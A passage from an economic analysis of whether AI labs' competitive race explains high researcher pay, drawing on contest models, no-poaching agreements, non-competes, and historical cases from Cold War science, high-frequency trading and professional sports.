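| 2 | $18.8bn | $37.5bn |
| 3 | $16.7bn | $50.0bn |
| 4 | $14.1bn | $56.3bn |
| 5 | $12.0bn | $60.0bn |

As more labs join the race, each has a smaller chance of winning and a little less to gain from one more month. But more labs are then bidding for the same people, which could push pay up even as the most each lab would offer falls.

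A lab can race harder when it has more rivals, even though a month is then worth less to it. In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their compute into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. This is mainly because Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same as labs join, so each lab's own haste adds less of it and the lab has less reason to slow down. When Gan instead kept the danger from each lab fixed, the prize gave labs the most reason to hurry with three labs, and less with four or five.

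The reverse can happen when a rival drops out. If one of Gan's three labs nearly stops, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, because each now has a better chance of winning and more to lose in a catastrophe. But they are now effectively in a two-lab race, which raises the value of a month from about $16.7 billion to about $18.7 billion. Labs' speed is therefore an unreliable guide to the race premium.

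Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that competition speeds up development, although in their model companies divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, more of the pool goes into speed. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

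The premium depends on how much better it is to win than to lose, so high pay doesn't show that a lab expects to profit from the race as a whole. Suppose a lab's managers thought the race would leave them $100 billion worse off on average than if nobody had started it. If winning was still $1 trillion better than losing, they would value a month's lead as highly as if they expected to profit from the race.

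### Danger and the decision to stop

The premium counts only the benefit of better odds of winning, but arriving sooner can also be more dangerous. In Gan's model, each lab keeps moving compute into research until the extra danger exactly cancels the benefit of arriving earlier. If a month gained by hiring a researcher added as much danger as a month gained with compute, the lab would be no better off and would pay nothing for that month.

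A lab would pay the full premium if the researcher could save time without adding danger, or if its managers thought the danger was small or unavoidable. That makes it hard to apply Gan's figures to pay. The fitted value of κ depends on managers worrying a great deal about catastrophe, while the $16.7 billion premium makes sense only if they don't worry about hiring one more researcher. Since nobody collects a prize after a catastrophe, a manager who put the probability of catastrophe at 75% would also have to cut the premium by three quarters.

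Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest case for treating the danger as unavoidable. If a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system anyway, and a disaster would ruin both sides, a lab faces the same harm whether it goes first or second. Its choice then depends only on the advantage of winning. Tan concludes that making the potential catastrophe larger doesn't slow the race.

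This depends heavily on the rival going ahead whatever happens. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan argues that this model describes the situation before a race begins, not one already under way. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. In Gan's model, labs that lose still get a third of the prize's value, and their own speed adds to the danger, so the harm from a disaster remains part of their calculation.

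If danger can make labs slow down or stop, it can end the race premium without anyone winning. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop development for good. Both remain at risk of a disaster until both have stopped. Roughly, if another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the company carries on. If the chance of disaster is 5%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

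When two competing companies can each see immediately that the other has stopped, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a company would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. If they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, each may fear stopping alone, and both may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if they don't trust each other to be rational.

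A company can slow down instead of stopping for good. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examined when two companies would do this voluntarily. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety threshold that moves forward at a steady rate.

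If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety progress, and racing at full speed all the time is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two evenly matched companies each get a payoff of 0.40 if they both keep pace with safety, 16% more than the roughly 0.345 they get if they race. But a company with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would get about 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing too.

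The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe don't hire anyone either, but the implication for pay seems clear. Companies that are keeping pace with safety could already go faster, so they have no use for a researcher who only speeds them up. If managers stopped expecting a race and started expecting restraint, that researcher's race premium could suddenly disappear, even if the prize, the danger and the researcher's abilities stayed the same. A safety researcher might become more valuable, because safety progress would now limit how fast the companies go, although the rival would also benefit from that work.

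Secrecy makes restraint harder to keep up. If a company can develop a model for months before its rival finds out, it can build a larger lead. Fudenberg and Koh found that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a researcher who could help build a hidden lead might still command a race premium while both companies claimed to be holding back.

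## Would the researchers collect the premium, or would someone else?

With Gan's values, a researcher who brought the end of a lab's takeoff forward by about four hours would be worth roughly $90 million to the lab by improving its odds of winning the race. That is the most the lab would pay, but it would rather hire the same person for $1 million. Its shareholders would then keep the other $89 million, unless someone else with something scarce to sell captured it.

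### Pay depends on the next-best offer

Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to Lab A and $8 million to Lab B, and could earn $1 million outside the frontier labs. If both labs bid, B drops out at $8 million. A hires the researcher for slightly more than that and keeps nearly $2 million.

If B stops hiring, A only has to beat the $1 million and keeps nearly $9 million. A no-poaching agreement, in which companies promise not to recruit each other's staff, has the same effect. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies of making such agreements. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle their employees' claims.

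Pay also falls when many researchers could do the same job. If three equally good researchers apply to two labs that each have room for only one, the researcher left out can offer to work for less, and the other two have to match that offer or lose their places.

Good researchers seem to be scarce for now. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading researchers had far outgrown supply. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a headhunter estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Training more of them quickly is hard because people learn the job by running models on ten thousand chips or more, which only a few companies have.

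Economists measure this kind of scarcity with the labour supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose a fiercer race doubles what labs would pay for any given number of researchers, and each 1% increase in the number of researchers lowers the value of an additional one by about 1%.

| Labour supply elasticity | Rise in pay per researcher | Rise in number of researchers | Rise in the labs' wage bill |
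|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 100% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% | 100% |

The labs spend twice as much in every row. Existing researchers get all the extra money if nobody new can do the work, but most of it goes to newcomers if higher pay attracts many of them. The elasticity of supply is probably close to zero over a few months and much higher over several years, so existing researchers would do best early in a race.

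Labs can also make individual researchers easier to replace. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr, the Chinese news site whose article 华尔街见闻 republished, that the company's AI research division keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires all of the other. Some companies instead try to hire people before they can collect a better offer. One scheme gives new graduates a signing bonus of three months' pay if they start within a week, two months' pay if they start within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks.

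Competition for staff might not outlast the race. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. This is mainly because models cost a great deal to train and little to run. If they are right, researchers who helped a lab win could have only one large employer left to bargain with, so they would need to collect their share of the premium before then.

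### Chips and start-up owners

A lab needs chips as well as people to gain a month in the race. If it has 1,000 researchers and only enough chips to keep 1,000 busy, one more researcher adds little, however much a month is worth. The lab would rather spend the money on chips, so chip sellers can charge more.

With Gan's values, 2% more research compute saves one of three evenly matched labs about 3.4 days. If the prize is $1 trillion, the resulting improvement in the lab's odds of winning is worth roughly $1.9 billion. A seller with the only spare chips could in principle charge nearly that much. If chips became plentiful while good researchers stayed scarce, more of the money would go to the researchers, unless labs could use the extra chips to replace them.

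A researcher's previous employer can take a share too. According to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026), Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI, license its technology and pay the company about $100 million. That is nearly $5 million per researcher, but it goes to the company, so investors probably get part of it.

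A researcher, unlike a chip, can leave. Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought in Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, and part of his team at Character.ai. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that he announced in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI. A lab that expects researchers to leave will pay them less up front and more for each year they stay.

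### What a lab loses when a rival hires

Losing an auction usually leaves a bidder no worse off, but *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales that harm the losers by an amount that depends on who wins. Its main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them.

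Jehiel and colleagues add that a superstar's price will also reflect the profits an employer would lose if a competitor hired that person. For a lab, this loss is the researcher's denial value.

Suppose three labs are tied in the race and one researcher could save any of them a month. No researcher could save that much time, but the proportions are the same for an hour. The lab that hires the researcher raises its chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points, and each of the others loses half of that, or 0.83 points. If a rival would otherwise hire the researcher, the lab also avoids losing 0.83 points, so the hire is worth 2.5 points to it, 50% more than if no rival would hire them.

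With N level labs, the hiring lab's gain comes equally from the N − 1 others, so denial adds 1/(N − 1). Gan's model doesn't include hiring, but its contest formula gives these values for a $1 trillion prize:

| Number of labs | Worth of a month gained | Worth of denying it to a rival | Added by denial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $18.8bn | $18.8bn | 100% | $37.5bn |
| 3 | $16.7bn | $8.3bn | 50% | $25.0bn |
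| 4 | $14.1bn | $4.7bn | 33% | $18.8bn |
| 5 | $12.0bn | $3.0bn | 25% | $15.0bn |

Keeping a researcher from a rival adds nothing if the researcher's only other offer comes from a university. It adds less if the rival has no spare chips and couldn't make much use of another researcher.

When two evenly matched labs bid against each other for a researcher, both can end up worse off than if the researcher had retired. Suppose, ignoring any earlier sales, that the researcher would improve either lab's odds by an amount worth $2 million. The lab that hires the researcher gains $2 million and the other loses $2 million, so each will bid up to $4 million, the difference between the two outcomes. The winner then pays the researcher $4 million for a $2 million gain, which leaves it $2 million down, the same as the loser.

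This gives labs a strong reason to agree not to bid. But Jehiel and colleagues point out that when the other buyers stay away, any one buyer can break the agreement and buy cheaply. A secret no-poaching agreement would therefore be hard to keep unless the labs could punish cheats or pay each other to comply.

When more than two labs compete, some may leave the bidding to others. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, found that a buyer's best strategy can be to stay out of a sale, even though it suffers if the wrong rival wins. For example, two followers might both want to keep a brilliant researcher away from the leader, but each would prefer the other to pay. Bids could then fall well short of the full denial value.

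A follower has good reason to care which rival hires the researcher. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of two others that are level. With Gan's κ and a $1 trillion prize, a follower loses $9.3 billion if the leader gains a month, but only $3.8 billion if the other follower does. It would therefore pay up to $5.5 billion to have the researcher join the other follower instead of the leader.

In Jehiel and colleagues' model, a seller can collect this money too. The seller warns each buyer that refusing to take part will send the goods to the rival that buyer fears most. If the total harm to the losers is greater than the value to any buyer, the seller earns the most by taking everyone's money and selling to nobody.

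A researcher would struggle to do this, because the labs would have to believe the threat. But companies sometimes help a competitor's employees go somewhere else. An insider at a large Chinese technology company told 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to hire each of them. If they refuse, the company encourages them to start their own companies and helps them find investors, which would also take them away from the competitor.

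### Paying people not to work

Google DeepMind has used a more direct method in Britain, noncompete contracts. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), some senior researchers who leave have to spend a year on paid "garden leave" before they can join a rival. Fortune put the usual period at six to twelve months, and TechSpot reported that it depends on seniority and role. Google defended the contracts as standard.

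If a lab chooses to pay a researcher $1 million to stay home for a year, it presumably thinks the delay is worth about that much. The rival goes without the researcher's work, and what the researcher knows about the lab's plans goes out of date. But this is weak evidence that the lab expects a small lead to decide the race. Banks pay for garden leave too, and a lab may enforce it on one person mainly to discourage others from leaving.

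Garden leave can also hold down the pay of people who never leave. In the earlier example, Lab B would pay $8 million for the researcher. If B had to wait a year, it might offer only $3 million, and A could keep the researcher for slightly more than that. The contract would move about $5 million a year from the researcher to A's shareholders. A researcher who expected this could demand more money before signing, but many people signed before anyone was offering such sums.

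California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, while British courts will if the employer can show that they are reasonable. According to a British government working paper quoted in the Law Gazette, fear of legal trouble may lead employees to obey even clauses that a court would be unlikely to enforce.

Britain may soon change its rules on non-competes. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reported that Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter signed by 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. The prime minister promised legislation on non-competes in October 2026, but Crane (2026) noted in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the government had not yet decided what it would contain.

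The competition authority, the CMA (2026), supports banning non-competes for people below a salary threshold and limiting their length for those above it, so the best-paid researchers could still have to wait before joining a rival. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to respond to a ban with more garden leave. Employers would then have to pay researchers while they waited, but rivals would still be bidding for people who couldn't start at once.

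DeepMind has lost people despite all this. An analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that it was losing ground in the market for talent while OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining.

### The trade in recipes

Rivals often want what a researcher already knows as much as the researcher's future work. 华尔街见闻 describes Chinese labs competing for training "recipes", which include how large to make a model, how to mix its data and which tricks work. Much of this knowledge comes from failure. One full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, and going in the wrong direction can waste far more than several researchers earn in a year.

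The race premium includes the value of catching up sooner, but not of avoiding that waste. Catching up sooner matters only to a lab that is behind, because the leader already has its own recipe.

This can let a follower outbid the leader for the leader's own staff. In the earlier example, the leader is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals. If a recruit's knowledge saved one of them a month, that follower would gain about $13 billion. The leader would lose only $9.3 billion, because the other follower would bear the rest of the loss. If that knowledge were all that mattered, the follower would win the bidding.

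The leader would outbid the followers for a researcher who knows no secrets but whose new discoveries could save any of the three labs a month. Including denial value, the leader would pay up to $27.8 billion to keep the researcher from a follower, while the follower would pay up to $22.3 billion to keep the researcher from the leader. Followers should therefore most want people who know the leader's methods, and the leader should most want people who might discover something new, though most good researchers offer some of both.

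The first person to leave with a recipe can charge the most for it, because the second has less to tell that is new. Some candidates can't charge anything, because a lab can learn part of a recipe without hiring them. 华尔街见闻 reports that people start describing their team's methods to competitors in job interviews.

华尔街见闻 gives two examples of recruits whose knowledge seems to have helped their new employers. Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. According to the article, Zhou quickly made a breakthrough there that laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot and worked on training its K3 model to write code as an agent, one of Zhipu's strengths. Both examples are plausible, but ByteDance and Moonshot had many other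 good researchers, and nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without the recruits.

If recruits do carry recipes this well, leads won't last long. Gan similarly argues that a lab that delays publishing its findings has a head start only until it publishes them. If a rival can hire someone who knows the recipe within three months, a discovery that would otherwise have put the leader a year ahead may keep it ahead for only three months. The leader then has less reason to pay for discoveries.

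### Shares in the likely winner

Labs also pay researchers in shares, whose value depends on which lab wins. A researcher who believes the leading lab's advantage is decisive may accept less cash from it in return for shares.

In Gan's baseline, a lab is worth $400 billion if it wins the race and $100 billion if it loses. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other. Investors who agreed with Gan's odds would give the leader a 55% chance of winning and value it at about $265 billion. They would give each rival a 22% chance and value it at about $167 billion.

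A researcher who thinks the lead is nearly decisive might give the leader a 90% chance and each follower 5%. On those odds the leader is worth $370 billion, so $1 million of its shares at the investors' price seems worth about $1.4 million. At the investors' price, $1 million of a follower's shares seems worth only $690,000. To match $1 million in the leader's shares, a follower would have to offer about $1.4 million in cash or $2 million in its own shares.

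This works only if the researcher is more confident than the investors. If investors also gave the leader a 90% chance, its shares would already cost more, and $1 million of them would be worth $1 million to the researcher too. Employees may also want a discount for shares they can't easily sell, especially if they already depend on the company for their salary. But someone who expects AI to replace human researchers soon has a reason to prefer shares to promised high pay in later years, since the shares could keep their value after the job is gone.

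ByteDance, unusually, lets some of its AI staff make this choice. According to 华尔街见闻, it issues "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot, only to people in its AI businesses. Holders can take more of these shares in place of cash from their bonus or pay package. Those who do are betting on ByteDance's AI, but the company reduces their risk by setting a price for the shares and offering to buy them back.

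A leading lab may also be able to pay less because of what people learn there. According to 华尔街见闻, many young AI researchers in China care more about "leverage" than immediate cash. They think helping train one of the best models will bring better opportunities later. This gives them a reason to accept lower pay even if they don't expect anyone to win the race permanently.

A follower therefore has to pay more to attract the same researcher, even if the researcher would achieve no more there. It may also have to replace shares the researcher would lose by leaving the leader early. High pay at a follower can be a sign that researchers doubt its chances.

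## Have earlier races raised specialists' pay without making them more productive?

American physicists earned more when the Pentagon spent more on research in the early 1980s, and American football players earned more when a second league began bidding for them. Neither group had become better at its job. But the extra research money and the extra bidder could have raised pay even if small leads mattered no more than before. Baseball is better for measuring the value of a lead, because statisticians can hold a player's contribution fixed and estimate how much revenue the same player would bring to different teams.

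### Engineers in the Cold War

In the 1950s, American employers complained that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists. Freeman and Salzman describe a huge increase in demand as the United States tried to overtake the Soviet Union in space technology. Yet a lasting shortage is odd, because employers who can't fill vacancies should raise pay until they can.

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained that a shortage could persist because employers take time to raise pay, and demand may have grown again before they catch up. Suppose engineers earn $10,000, and the salary that would end the shortage rises from that level by $1,600 a year for three years. If employers close half the remaining gap each year, the shortfall in pay still grows over those three years.

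| Year | Salary that would end the shortage | Gap before the raise | Raise | Salary after the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,600 | $1,600 | $800 | $10,800 |
| 2 | $13,200 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $14,800 | $2,800 | $1,400 | $13,400 |
| 4 | $14,800 | $1,400 | $700 | $14,100 |
| 5 | $14,800 | $700 | $350 | $14,450 |

Demand stops growing after the third year, but pay keeps rising. Someone who saw only the salaries might think the race was still getting fiercer in year five.

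In *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, Arrow (1958) modelled pay for several kinds of specialist who can partly replace one another. If demand keeps rising steadily, pay eventually rises steadily too, but always stays below the level that would end the shortage. It falls further below that level when employers are slower to raise pay. Pay can also rise in fields where demand hasn't grown. If physicists become expensive, for example, some employers will hire mathematicians instead.

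This was mostly theory. Arrow and Capron themselves remarked on "how little direct evidence is available" of a shortage, as *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* (Issues in Science and Technology) notes.

Better evidence came four decades later. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with the wages scientists and engineers reported in a large government survey. Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

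If the government had spent all the extra money on physicists, it would have paid 11% more and got only about 4.5% more of their work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research spending works may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count raises as research.

The pattern across fields makes it unlikely that better tools caused the raises. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999), Goolsbee found large effects on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work mattered to the Pentagon. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers didn't get the same raises. Computers were spreading through engineering in those years, but would presumably have helped chemical engineers too.

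More spending can also make researchers more productive by giving them better equipment. That probably didn't matter much here, since Romer notes that salaries made up most research spending and that university researchers spent only 5% to 7% of their budgets on equipment in the 1990s. Still, Goolsbee measured wages, not discoveries, so the evidence that productivity didn't change is indirect.

The supply of scientists and engineers responded slowly. American universities awarded no more undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981, although the number rose and fell in between. Master's degrees in engineering rose by about 70%, but foreign students earned a growing share of them. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates they awarded each year to non-citizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number for citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.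 Romer thinks supply responded slowly partly because students knew little about what they would earn. When a research assistant asked 60 leading science and engineering departments for information, none sent figures on the spread of their graduates' salaries.

So Cold War pay seems to have risen mainly because budgets grew. The race with the Soviet Union helps explain why Congress voted the money, but engineers' pay would probably have risen as much if Congress had voted it for some other reason. The Soviet Union wasn't offering jobs to the same engineers, so an American employer had little reason to pay extra to keep them from the other side. (The exception was just after the Second World War, when both countries wanted Germany's rocket engineers.)

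Employers outside the race had to pay more too. Postrel quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that got no federal money but had to match the federally funded wages of electrical engineers. They could then afford less research of their own.

### What happened to physicists when the boom ended

NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. Much of the expensive development work was over by then, and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War. A spending boom can therefore end well before the race that started it.

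The effect on physicists was severe. Alpher, Fiske and Porter recalled in *Physics manpower* that a generation had been used to "automatic careers", with choosing among attractive jobs as their main problem. Europhysics News (1971) reported that by 1970, close to 40% of experienced physicists with doctorates who were looking for new jobs left the field. Almost 6% of the US citizens who got physics degrees that year went to Europe to work, about ten times the normal rate. Grodzins found in *Where Have All the Physicists Gone?* that about as many people with doctorates were working in physics in 1973 as in 1968, even though universities had trained thousands more in the meantime.

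Freeman (1975), in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market*, explained the boom and the slump together with a cobweb model, in which high pay attracts students who finish their training years later, when employers may no longer want them. Someone who started a doctorate in 1964, when research budgets were growing fast, might have looked for a first job in 1970. The new graduates pushed pay down, which discouraged the next group of students, making another shortage more likely.

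Physicists' prospects got worse between 1966 and 1970, though they knew as much physics as before, because funding fell and the number of physicists grew. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and harder still to find any separate effect of the United States pulling ahead of the Soviet Union.

### Racing for milliseconds

In high-frequency trading, by contrast, the value of being first is easy to see. Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while traders in New York buy and sell shares in a fund that follows the same index. When the price in Chicago jumps, the fund's shares stay on sale at the old price for a moment. The first trader to buy them makes a nearly certain profit, and a trader who arrives a millisecond later gets nothing.

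Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used millisecond-level records from 2005 to 2011 to find these opportunities. Over that period, competition cut their median duration from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit on each unit traded hardly changed.

The firms paid a lot for this speed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York. It cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

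The study has data on trading profits and spending on speed but not on wages, so it can't show whether engineers at trading firms got raises. But it suggests how their value could have gone up. In 2005, a firm that was five milliseconds slower than its rivals could probably still take some opportunities. By 2011, five milliseconds was most of the time an opportunity lasted. An engineer who could remove that delay would have become more valuable to the firm, even though the engineer's skill and the profit from a typical race hadn't changed. In the terms used for AI labs, this is a rise in κ with no change in the prize.

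A small prize can support an expensive race if traders compete for it often enough. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found that an average race was worth only about half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. But it estimated that these races were together worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

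The firms didn't keep all of this. In later work with other economists, Budish found that stock exchanges make substantial profits by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to the exchanges' own. Like chip makers in the AI race, exchanges can charge every competitor for what it needs to keep up.

This race hasn't ended, but Budish and colleagues proposed a way to end it. Exchanges could collect orders for a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction, giving priority to the best price instead of the earliest arrival. Being one millisecond faster would then help only if news broke in the last millisecond before an auction, or about 1% of the time. An engineer who had spent years learning to save a millisecond would lose most of that skill's value overnight. Traders could still profit from trading well, but a small lead in speed would rarely decide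 who got the profits.

### The price of one more win

A baseball player's contribution is easier to measure than a researcher's. Statisticians estimate how many more games a team wins with a given player than with an easily available replacement. They can then ask what those wins are worth.

Gennaro (2009), in *Estimating the Dollar Value of Players*, estimated a player's dollar value from how a team's revenue changes with the number of games it wins in a season and with its chance of reaching the playoffs. Reaching the playoffs brings in extra money for up to five years because new season-ticket holders tend to stay. A player worth four wins would bring the New York Mets $10.5 million if the team would otherwise win 80 games, and $20.5 million if it would otherwise win 88. The player raises the team's chance of reaching the playoffs by 9 percentage points in the first case and 34 in the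 second.

Gennaro estimated that Carlos Beltran, one of the Mets' stars, was worth $26.2 million if he added five wins to a team that would win 85 games without him. Of that, $6.4 million was ordinary value from the wins themselves. The other $19.8 million, about three quarters, was much like a race premium, because it came from raising the team's chance of a playoff place from 21% to 65%. On a team that would win 81 games without him, he would have been worth $16.9 million, less than his $18 million salary.

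The player's value also fell if the team was likely to reach the playoffs without him, just as a researcher's race premium falls when the lab's lead is secure. His value was also low if the team had little chance of the playoffs even with him. Gennaro gives the example of Ralph Kiner, whom the baseball executive Branch Rickey told "We could have finished last without you" when Kiner was the star of a terrible team.

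The Mets weren't unusual. *Diamond Dollars*, a book extract by Gennaro in The Hardball Times, compares what teams gained from their 81st win of a season, when they had almost no chance of reaching the playoffs, with what they gained from their 90th.

| Team | 81st win | 90th win |
|---|---|---|
| New York Yankees | $1.1m | $4.3m |
| New York Mets | $1.4m | $4.2m |
| Atlanta Braves | $1.2m | $2.1m |
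| Minnesota Twins | $0.6m | $1.6m |
| Average of all teams | $0.9m | $2.8m |

On average, a win near the playoff line was worth about three times as much. The difference was smaller for the Braves, perhaps because their fans had grown used to the playoffs and no longer rewarded the team much for reaching them.

These figures are estimates of revenue. As with researchers, the price depends on the next-best offer, so a team near the playoff line must pay close to $20.5 million for the four-win player only if another team in the same position also bids. Baseball Prospectus' *Explaining Spending* describes how its author first assumed that the market price of a win must roughly equal its average value to teams, but later rejected the idea. Gennaro's method leaves out the benefit of keeping a player away from a close rival, so a player could be worth more to a team than the estimate.

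### When a second league starts bidding

The National Football League (NFL) was the only major employer of professional football players in the United States until 1983, when the United States Football League (USFL) began play with 12 teams. The figures up to 1984 come from the Los Angeles Times' *NFL Salaries Up 25%, Average $162,000*, and the last figure comes from the Los Angeles Times (1987).

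| Year | Average NFL pay | Annual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $90,000 | |
| 1982 | $105,000 | 17% |
| 1983 | $130,000 | 24% |
| 1984 | $162,000 | 25% |
| 1987 | $230,000 | 12% a year from 1984 |

The newspaper attributed the 1983 and 1984 increases largely to competition from the USFL. That is plausible, but pay was already rising quickly. Had it kept growing at the 1982 rate, the average would have reached about $143,000 by 1984, so the new league might account for only $19,000 of the increase. This estimate is unreliable, though, because it relies on a single year's growth, and a players' strike interrupted the 1982 season.

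NFL teams also had more money to spend. According to The Coffin Corner (1988), they shared $2.1 billion from the three main television networks between 1982 and 1986, or about $15 million per team each year. Because the extra buyers and bigger budgets arrived at almost the same time, we can't separate their effects using average pay. Either could have raised pay without players becoming better at football.

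The USFL played its last game in July 1985, after losing about $200 million. It sued the NFL for monopolising football and won, but the jury awarded it $1, which the law tripled to $3. NFL pay then rose about half as fast as before. It may have kept rising because players had contracts lasting several years and television money was still coming in.

A bidding war can end in a merger. In Che and Humphreys's (2015) model of a league facing a new rival, wages rise if the rival gets started, and both leagues then have a reason to merge so that they can stop bidding against each other. The NFL did this in 1966, when it agreed to merge with a rival, the American Football League, and to hold a joint draft in which only one team got the rights to each college player.

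Baseball's history is similar. LeRoy describes how the National League survived a series of challengers between 1882 and 1915 by absorbing successful ones and buying out others. Kahn (2000), in *The Sports Business as a Labor Market Laboratory*, reviewed a wider range of research and found considerable evidence that sports employers hold pay down when players have no other employers to choose from.

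Pay could fall sharply once a race ended. In 1914 and 1915, the Federal League competed with the two established baseball leagues, whose clubs gave their stars large raises to keep them. After it folded, the Boston Red Sox tried to cut Tris Speaker's salary to about $9,000, a reduction of at least 40%. The club could point out that his batting average had slipped for three years in a row. But when Speaker refused, Boston traded him to Cleveland, where he had the best average in the American League that season. He is only one player, but his case shows that a pay cut may be poor evidence of someone's ability.

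### How the AI race differs

AI labs combine features of all these cases. Their budgets are growing quickly, as military research budgets did, and new companies are bidding for the same people, as the USFL did. They may also value a small lead more than they used to, like a baseball team two wins short of the playoffs. But a baseball team that loses a close race still wants good players the next season. If managers think the AI race will happen only once, they have a reason to bid more while it lasts and much less reason to keep paying afterwards.

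The biggest difference is that the AI race may make researchers more productive. A baseball team's revenue doesn't help its players hit the ball, but a lab can use its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Even without better models, a growing budget can raise a researcher's productivity by paying for more chips. That effect was probably small for Cold War physicists, whose employers spent most of their research money on salaries, but it could be large at a lab that spends most of its money on computing.

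Automation could also change how the boom ends. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 because AI researchers are well paid might finish in 2031, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The graduates would then arrive too late, as many physicists did in 1970. But competition for jobs could increase before they graduate, because a lab can run more copies of an automated researcher as soon as it has the chips.

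## What does pay at AI labs since 2023 show?

Most of the famous figures for AI researchers' pay come from offers that someone described to a journalist. The researchers have rarely confirmed them, and a company that loses staff may want its rival's offers to sound outrageous. Company accounts are more reliable, but they combine researchers' pay with that of lawyers, recruiters and sales staff.

### Meta's hundred-million-dollar offers

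AI specialists were already expensive before the current race. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in the mid-2010s, and the highest pay in the field had reached $500,000 by 2017. Around 2023, after ChatGPT's success, top-level software engineers could earn more than $700,000.

The labs were still small in 2023. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees that year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

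Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025. That summer, the company set up a lab to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, visited researchers at home to recruit them. Press reports put the largest pay packages at $300 million over four years.

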